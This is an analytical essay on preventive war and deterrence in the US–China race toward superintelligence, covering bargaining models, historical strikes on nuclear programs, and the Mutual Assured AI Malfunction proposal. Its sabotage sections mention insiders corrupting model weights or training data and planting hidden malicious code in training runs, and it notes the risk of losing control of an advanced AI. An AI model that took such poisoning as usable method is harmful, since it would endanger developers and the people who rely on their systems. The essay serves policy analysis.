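A state that leads in AI could win some disputes even if it could not carry out a successful first strike. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The AI leader might therefore take territory that its rival values only slightly, but it could not safely threaten the rival's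 survival.

A rival government has to judge all this in advance, without seeing the leading state's best systems. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments may worry more about the threat of a decisive advantage as AI improves, even if it is still very uncertain whether such an advantage is technically possible.

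## Why a state might attack before its rival's AI matures

A government that expects a rival to dominate it later has a reason to attack while it can still win. Such a preventive attack is meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an assault the attacker believes is imminent. Karl Mueller of RAND notes, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that preemptive war may be legal but that merely preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often confuse the two terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), for example, uses "preemptive" for attacks on an unfinished superintelligence project. Under the usual definitions, nearly any strike on a data center to stop a training run would be preventive.

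### Why governments fight at all

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why two rational governments would fight instead of agreeing on a settlement that avoids this destruction. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, illustrates the puzzle with two states, A and B, that are dividing territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all the territory, but the fighting destroys some of its value.

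Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. From fighting, A expects 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, of the original value, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Together they expect only 0.8, so any division that gives A more than 0.48 and less than 0.68 is better than war for both.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a bargain. One is private information. If B thinks A has only a 40 percent chance of winning, it expects A to accept anything above 0.32. An offer of 0.35 then looks generous to B, but A knows it can expect 0.48 from fighting. A can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same announcement to get a better offer.

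The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it. No court or police force can make a powerful state honor an agreement once the state has more to gain by breaking it.

Fearon also considered indivisible prizes, which might seem to describe a race with only one winner. Powell shows that a bargain exists even then. For example, two countries could draw lots for the right to build superintelligence, with odds that match their chances in a war. But the loser would have reason to ignore the result, so Powell treats this case as another commitment problem.

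### What a rival can see of an AI project

A foreign government can find data centers in satellite images and use their size and power supply to estimate their computing capacity. But it can't see which models are running inside or how capable they are, especially if the developer keeps its best systems for internal use. Two governments could therefore agree on how many chips each side has and still disagree about who is ahead.

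Both sides also have reasons to mislead. A leading state might understate its progress to avoid an attack, or exaggerate it to win concessions. It may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, an enemy that has seen a cyberweapon demonstrated can repair the flaw the weapon exploits. Companies add to the confusion by making optimistic claims about AGI, which help them attract investment.

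A well-placed spy or an agreed inspection could correct some of these mistakes, but better information doesn't always prevent war. In the standard information-based models, a state that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always prefers conceding that much to fighting. Powell's counterexample is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as it learned more. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east. Beijing might likewise conclude from an inspection of an American AI project that its worst fears were correct.

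### A worked example of shifting power

Powell traces preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power, and a simple example shows how they cause it. Two states compete for one unit of value in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5, but that falls to 0.1 after the first period, when its rival's AI matures. It would lose 0.2 units by fighting, whenever the war happened.

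If it fights now, the declining state expects

0.5 × 10 − 0.2 = 4.8.

Peace is worth much less. In the first period, the most the rival can hand over is the whole unit. Nine units then remain, and the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 9 − 0.2, or 0.7, from fighting for them. The rival never has to give it more than that, whatever it promised earlier. The best peace is therefore worth

1 + 0.7 = 1.7,

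and the declining state fights.

Yet if the rival would also lose 0.2 units by fighting, it too expects 4.8 from war, so both states would prefer to split the ten units equally. To keep that bargain, the rival would have to hand over four units after it had become strong enough to give up only 0.7. It would gain 3.3 units by breaking its word, and the declining state knows this in advance.

Nuclear weapons can reverse the result by making war more damaging. If war does 5 units of damage to the declining state, fighting now is worth nothing to it. It also can't credibly threaten to fight later, so it may get only the single unit from the first period, but that is still better than war. With these odds, it prefers peace whenever war would do it more than 4 units of damage.

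A slower decline can also preserve peace. Suppose the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05. After the first step, the declining state could still expect 0.45 × 9 − 0.2, or 3.85, from a war, so the rival has to offer it that much. Peace is then worth up to 4.85, slightly more than attacking at the start. The same is true at every later step, so the state ends up just as weak but never has a good reason to attack.

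| Situation | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden decline, war costs 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.7 | War |
| Sudden decline, war costs 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| Decline in eight steps, war costs 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.85 | Peace |

The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that both sides know the odds and that one war settles everything. A real attack might only delay the rival's AI by a year or two, and the attacker might then have to strike again. AI could also make both economies grow so fast that a small share of future output would be worth more than a large share of today's. But a government that feared for its survival might consider defeat worse than getting nothing. The declining state could also steal the technology or find allies instead of fighting. And if AI made it possible to block nuclear retaliation, a leader could no longer count on nuclear weapons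 to ensure that an attacker would suffer heavy damage.

Powell describes two related dangers. The first is that a concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1967, for example, whoever held the Golan Heights would be stronger in the next dispute. Similarly, if Washington sold advanced chips to China to settle some other quarrel, China would be in a better position to make further demands. The second is that a state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than removing the threat once. A country that had to match every new generation of AI weapons might attack for this reason.

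### How likely an attack is

In a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could create such pressures. RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). In plainer words, they are:

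- what kind of shift in power leaders expect, including how fast it would come and how long it would last
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once it is stronger

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to an attack. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

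The worked example suggests one reason for the second finding. Suppose a state with an AGI monopoly would win a war now with probability 0.9 but only 0.5 once its rival catches up. Its chance of winning falls by 0.4, as it did for the declining state, but it starts from a much stronger position. It prefers war at any cost below 8, while the state trying to prevent a monopoly prefers war only at a cost below 4. The monopolist's AI might also reduce the cost of war. The United States therefore has to consider its own temptation to attack as well as China's.

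China might have little interest in attacking first. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to wait for the Americans to reach AGI, then steal or copy the results and use them better. An attack might spoil that plan. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Fearon, in the same volume, thinks decisive weapons or an AGI-driven change in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify a preemptive attack.

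These arguments give good reasons to expect no war, but nobody can check the RAND conclusion against past cases of the same kind, because no state has ever had AGI.

### When belief in AI raises the danger

According to the RAND study, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring rapid change, explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. These beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because governments act on what they expect.

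To add such doubts to the worked example, suppose the declining state isn't sure that its rival's AI will work, and will find out only after the first period. If the AI fails, the odds stay even. When war costs 0.2, the state attacks if it thinks the chance that the AI will work is above about 14 percent. When war costs 3.5, it attacks only if it puts that chance above 50 percent. When war costs 4 or more, it doesn't attack, however likely it thinks the AI is to work. Persuading a government that AI is powerful can therefore lead it to attack, but only if it expects the cost of war to be low enough.

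This is awkward for anyone who wants governments to take AI seriously. Clark describes a choice between informing policymakers fully about the technology and saying little in the hope that it proves stabilizing when it arrives. He recognizes that withholding information from them sounds crazy, but thinks the case for telling them everything isn't conclusive. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He concedes that the US government has little influence on this compared with companies that profit from the opposite message.

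Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a government that learned late about a rival's powerful AI would see the balance of power shift suddenly, and sudden shifts are the most dangerous kind. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when each side must guess what the other can do. In her view, a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because everyone would have the same expectations. Her argument addresses the problem of private information better than the problem of commitment, because a transparent race could still show one government that it was about to lose.

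Leaders need to believe in the danger before they will negotiate about it. Telling them both what AI might do and how uncertain that is would be better than hiding either. A government that doubts that its rival will gain a decisive lead has less reason to start a war to prevent it.

### The trap in racing for superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence also imply that racing is likely to provoke a war. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

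They see three ways in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and find fault with each:

1. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
2. It might hide its progress. A project of this size would use so much energy and equipment, and so many researchers, that China would probably notice.
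3. Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. That requires a close contest, which would leave no spare time for safety.

If China can steal American AI research, the American lead shrinks and the United States gains less from racing. But preventing theft makes an attack more attractive to China, and extreme security might also make the project easier to destroy by concentrating it in a few places.

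Katzke and Futerman think a rival might launch a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that it would not lead to full-scale war because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The game is evidence that people find this reasoning persuasive, though its players faced no real consequences.

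They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their published table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did. If the racing state gets the 2 instead, the payoffs match a trust dilemma, and a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine.

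The threshold is that low because the payoffs they chose make mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and escape attack would assign very different values. The first half of their argument is stronger. Anyone who defends racing because the winner will dominate the world needs to explain why the losing side would not attack before that happens.

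### Programs that states attacked, and programs they left alone

Nuclear programs offer the closest historical test, because several governments have watched a rival approach a weapon that would change the balance between them.

Some American officials wanted to use their country's nuclear monopoly, which ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1950, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. A major policy review that year, NSC-68, rejected preventive war on moral and practical grounds. It argued that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces might still be able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. American intelligence had also overestimated the time available. Weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought 1953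 was the most likely date.

This case counts against the idea that monopolists are especially likely to attack. The United States held the kind of monopoly that worries RAND and expected to lose it, but did not attack to preserve it.

In 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would join or tolerate action against China's nuclear program. The Soviets showed no interest. State Department analysts later argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of a strike. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb a month later. American satellites had seen the test site, but analysts misjudged how much bomb material China had and expected no test before the end of the year. Analysts could similarly misjudge a rival's AI progress from satellite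 images of its data centers.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel could reach the target in one raid, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, had no nuclear weapons. After the raid, Iraq continued to seek them through a secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned the program's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

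Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and the United States then bombed three of its main sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended twelve days of fighting. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Patell and Guest note that the Trump administration thought it did not need Congress's approval and justified the strikes partly as the defense of another country. Iran and the United States were in conflict again by March 2026.

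The expected damage from war affected these decisions roughly as the theory predicts. Attackers chose targets that could hurt them but couldn't inflict a nuclear disaster, and the United States held back when it expected a larger war or a modest shift in power. Four cases cannot prove a rule, and leaders had other motives, including moral ones. The United States and China are also more dangerous opponents than Iraq or Iran, because each already has nuclear weapons.

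The historical record gives less reason to think that such attacks work. Iraq needed years to rebuild after losing one reactor, whereas an AI developer could copy a trained model to another site in minutes, although it would still need chips to run the model. A strike might cause a long delay if the rival's lead depended on a few enormous data centers, but the attacker could start a war and gain very little time if that lead depended on ideas that many researchers already knew.

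### Ways to discourage an attack

Mueller argues that AI can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive and deterrence then fails. He groups the ways to prevent that failure into three strategies.

The first strategy, denial, is to make an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can defend or conceal its data centers, protect its software and staff, and spread its equipment over many sites. It pays most of the costs in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works badly against cheap attacks. If a cyberattack costs almost nothing, a government may try it even when success is unlikely.

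Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on this approach in a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive a rival's progress without attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of the threats of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on.

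Dispersing and hardening data centers makes an attack on them less useful, but the transition could be dangerous. A rival that planned to strike them only as a last resort would lose that option once the work was finished, so it might feel pressure to act before then. The owner would reduce this danger by building gradually and giving some reassurance about how it meant to use its AI.

The second strategy is punishment. The United States and China both have forces that could retaliate for a missile strike on their data centers, so a large open attack would be very risky. But neither can credibly threaten nuclear war over a small act of sabotage. The victim may not know who was responsible, which makes better methods of tracing attacks valuable. Retaliation in kind could also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because it might accept the loss of its own weaker AI industry if it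 could also cripple the leader's.

The third is to make peace more attractive. Mueller compares a China facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war partly because they found the alternative intolerable. The United States could offer technology exchanges, joint development or more openness about its plans. Such rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side keeps its side of the bargain, because a one-time reward gives it no reason to keep doing so.

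A government will probably combine these strategies, but some of their measures conflict. It cannot fully protect its data centers while leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology might ease the rival's suspicion but also make it better at attacking. Mueller therefore favors measures that help one strategy without undermining the others, such as redundancy and better attribution.

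### Whether a promise can survive a decisive lead

To reassure its rivals, a state has to solve the commitment problem directly. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They call this policy "restraint" and the act that rivals fear "trampling".

They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change the people who hold it.

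The usual way to make a promise credible is to attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Kind of cost | Example | Weakness if the state gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only if the state breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Voters may forgive it, and other states may be unable to punish it |
| Paid at once, whatever happens later | The expense of mobilizing troops | An aggressive state would also pay, to gain time |
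| Paid later, whatever happens | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay this too |
| Paid at once, but recoverable by keeping the promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | The state might retake them by force |

In their mathematical model, a pledge restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. In the worked example above, the rival gains 3.3 units by abandoning an equal split, so the penalty for breaking a pledge would have to be at least that large. If AI greatly increased the value at stake, the penalty would have to grow too.

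Computer chips might serve as the valuable asset. The United States could keep a large number of them in another country and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States would have to overpower both its main victim and the host at once, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today.

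A stronger approach would remove the United States' ability to overpower other countries. Engineers might build AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals who were certain of such limits would not need to trust American intentions. But they would have to check that the limits worked, that no secret system lacked them and that nobody would build an unrestricted successor. Ordinary scientific research by AI could also lead to new weapons, so the limits might have to restrict much useful work.

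More modest measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programs and a larger role in decisions to strike first. It would have to word the law carefully, because an AI-enabled first strike might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. One earlier war powers bill might not have covered such a strike, since it defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that lasts more than a week and involves members of the armed forces. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were close.

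None of these promises would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Pledges would be too weak, and guarantees strong enough to work would require technology that does not yet exist. Patell and Guest consider that certainty unrealistic, because rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to destroy them.

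Given those doubts, a promise of restraint can prevent war even if rivals don't fully believe it. In the worked example where the loss from war is 3.5, a government attacks if it thinks the chance of a ruinous shift is above 50 percent. Measures that lowered its estimate from 60 percent to 40 percent would therefore prevent the attack. Restraint also doesn't have to be permanent if rivals expect to catch up. It is most likely to work early, while other countries can still inspect American systems and punish a broken promise.

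## Sabotage as deterrence: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that doubts its rival's promises might rely on threats instead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that looked likely to give it dominance, so none would attempt one.

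The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could destroy the other in retaliation. Much of the later debate has been about how far the comparison holds.

### How the proposal works

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, itself included. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it would rather disable the project than wait. The risk of losing control gives even the rival's allies a reason to object.

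Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same center, described the trigger most clearly when they answered critics in AI Frontiers in September 2025. They would treat an intelligence recursion as grounds for sabotage. Their example is a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

The attacker would then climb an escalation ladder. Spies first find out what to target. Next, an insider covertly corrupts a model's weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong on their own, so the developer may never realize what happened. If covert sabotage fails, the attacker can openly disrupt a data center's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Delaney's grimmer version of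 the ladder includes hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country.

Several measures are meant to keep these threats from causing a war:

- Governments explain the steps of the ladder to each other, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack.
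- They improve their cyberweapons, which makes missiles less necessary.
- Developers build large data centers far from cities.
- Rivals inspect each other's facilities, to tell a dangerous project from a building that runs consumer chatbots.
- No country hardens its AI facilities in a way that others could take as preparation for a bid for dominance.

The simplest version needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

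Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they are now. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which gives off too much heat to house underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money away from the race.

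### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction that great powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence and a recommendation that they make this arrangement more stable instead of trying to escape it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original paper blurred the two, and they criticized only the prediction.

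The argument for MAIM has changed since March 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues first presented it as the default, a situation that states are already in. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's measures would make more stable. The later position is easier to defend because it requires only that governments be tempted to attack, but it also means that stability won't come without deliberate effort.

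Evidence for the prediction would be hard to recognize because, as Booth and Reddie point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), a successful threat leaves no trace. If nobody attacks an American data center this year, that could mean that MAIM is working, that Chinese leaders don't fear American AI, or that they never considered an attack. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In the equilibrium of Root's model, both sides carry out sabotage that a working deterrent would have made unnecessary.

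### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation reliable enough to deter an attack, and find each missing or doubtful for AI.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line | AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| Each side can see missiles coming | A rival may hide a project, or others may misjudge it |
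| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can imitate other countries' methods |
| Forces able to retaliate survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | Developers could lose control of an advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet operate on these principles |

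Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAD is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program and call it preemption, though most such attacks would be preventive in the usual sense. A state doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike to sabotage a data center. The victim doesn't need to know who did it, either, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever the saboteur might be. In their view, MAIM also doesn't have to last as long as MAD has, only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

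They are right that MAIM doesn't need a secure second strike. Their argument about attribution is weaker, because elsewhere in the essay they rely on early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the victim won't know who objects or what would satisfy them.

The victim may also take a long time to find out who attacked it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis games played between June 2025 and April 2026, former federal officials and other players faced a Chinese influence campaign that grew into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Protest, hacking and sabotage overlapped, and the players struggled to determine who was responsible in time to respond.

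Michael Mazarr of RAND makes a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war between the two sides because neither could gain by striking first, but MAIM would make a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. A nuclear power would have carried out its threat only after a war had begun, while a state practicing MAIM would have to act in peacetime, based on what it believed a rival's software was about to become.

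### Delaney's odds

Delaney later restated the prediction as three premises, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader, and estimated the probability of each. Each estimate after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
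3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The best reason to doubt that China will expect disempowerment is that its leaders may not believe in superintelligence. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to it. Spies can report what a lab is doing but can't predict how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. Delaney replies that China watches American AI closely, that American labs probably can't keep technical progress secret, and that an acceleration lasting months or years would give Beijing time to revise its views. His argument therefore requires progress to be fast enough to give the United States a decisive lead but slow enough for China to notice.

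Fear of retaliation is the main reason to expect China to hold back even if it sees the danger. Nuclear powers have avoided major direct wars with each other, and a missile strike on a civilian data center is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Delaney answers that most countries put their sovereignty above everything else, and that strategic thinking can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

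The United States might refuse to back down because it thought China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. American politicians could also see a retreat as weakness, or the United States could move the work to hardened sites. Delaney argues, however, that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI dominance, and that China could prove its seriousness by escalating one step at a time. China would probably also agree to slow its own AI, which would let Washington call the pause a safety measure.

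Multiplying the three figures gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25 percent. Delaney says this treats the premises as largely independent. Independence isn't actually needed, because the multiplication works for any chain of probabilities in which each figure takes the earlier ones as given. The harder question is whether 60 percent is the right figure for an American retreat once China has attacked.

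Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Washington would yield, and Beijing can partly predict whether it would. China has an 80 percent chance of attacking if Washington would yield and a 30 percent chance if it wouldn't. Overall, China still attacks 60 percent of the time, but Washington now yields in 80 percent of those cases, which raises the joint probability to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent. An attack could also anger Americans and make Washington less likely to yield. If it cut the chance of yielding to 40 percent, the joint probability would be about 17 percent.

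The 25 percent also doesn't match Delaney's description of it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, and the first two premises together have a 42 percent chance of being true, whether or not the United States then backs down. The calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone persuades Washington not to race. China would then never attack, so the second premise would be false even though deterrence had worked.

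Delaney's estimate is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each gives 39 percent, and subtracting ten gives 15 percent. The estimate is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. It reflects one informed analyst's judgment and covers only one way MAIM could operate, in which China attacks, American AI falls behind schedule and the United States then gives way.

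### Seeing a rival's progress

A government can't sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it knows that the project exists and roughly how far along it is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China can count on knowing this.

Chips, data centers and total compute are the easiest things to observe, but they may be poor guides to capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American equivalents, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold recommends that intelligence agencies also track new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, none of which are visible in satellite images.

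They would have to do this across many organizations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites. Suppose a Chinese agency assesses each of twelve labs four times a year and wrongly raises the alarm 5 percent of the time. If one of those 48 assessments concerns a project that is dangerous, the agency would also expect two or three false alarms from the others. A false alarm could lead to an unnecessary attack, and a missed warning could lead to the domination that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

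Closer spying would reduce the errors, but an agent who can see how near a lab is to superintelligence can usually also steal its methods, and the lab can't tell which the agent came to do. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably sabotage too, because it reduces the leader's advantage. Arnold also expects AI to make states' lies about their progress more convincing.

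Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these difficulties but attribute them to the race toward superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that frightened governments with poor information would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. MAIM, they say, at least gives states a reason to accept inspections and devices that verify where chips are, which they are unlikely to adopt without pressure. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that inspections would begin in time. A government that has publicly promised to act on warnings will also find it harder to ignore a doubtful one.

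The American side has similar gaps. In its study of AGI, CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Stokes divides the contest into phases, such as one state being close to AGI or one state having it alone, but warns that these might blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

### Deciding when to act

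Even with perfect information, a government wouldn't know how much progress is too much. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem. The United States could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs, and no single step would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to find out. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as what is "reasonable". Delaney argues that although no rule specifies exactly when NATO would shoot down a Russian jet near its airspace, Russia is more careful than it would be if jets were never shot down.

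Those examples involve visible events, such as a power grid failing or a jet crossing a border. Research automation is gradual, and a lab where AI does 70 percent of the work may look the same from outside as one where AI does all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. They propose that governments clarify their limits through continuing talks and, if the talks fail, through early, mild sabotage.

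David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if those projections prove wrong. An earlier line would give more warning, but ordinary research would cross it more often.

### How much time sabotage would buy

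The case for sabotage depends on how long it delays a developer. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere, and that training spread over many sites would be harder to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, 2026) finds that cyberattacks have rarely had broad or lasting strategic effects, partly because sophisticated operations need more experts than attackers can assemble. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to remove much of that constraint. This would make sabotage more effective, but the country with the best AI, which MAIM is supposed to restrain, might gain the most.

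Suppose the leader is nine months from superintelligence and its rival is fifteen. An attack that delays the leader by six months makes them even. If the leader responds with sabotage that delays its rival by six months, the six-month gap returns and both reach superintelligence later. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome the delay, but it would not improve the rival's position. To prevent the leader from winning, the rival would have to keep attacking successfully while holding off attacks on itself.

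Sabotage might also work by destroying a country's trust in its own models. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its best models in weapons or intelligence work, where they would be most valuable for gaining a decisive advantage.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that halts its program loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. For example, if success is worth 100 and sabotage stops nine projects in ten, continuing is worth about 10 and halting is worth nothing. But if the rival offered a joint slowdown worth 40 to the state, the state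 should accept. The threat therefore works much better as part of a bargain than alone, but any bargain has to overcome the commitment problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning and hardened its facilities, other states would at least know its intentions. Against such a state, MAIM would slow the race and make it easier to follow but would not prevent it, which is a smaller benefit than the original paper promised.

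### The risk that an attack starts a war

Saboteurs can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague red lines work. If it deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centers, since China might fear a likely nuclear war more than a possible American superintelligence.

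Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the higher steps of the ladder, arguing that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier training happens in a small number of enormous buildings, which depend on fragile supply chains. They and Mazarr are partly describing different tasks. Delaying one training run might take a single intrusion, while keeping a large country from ever finishing one would take something much closer to a war.

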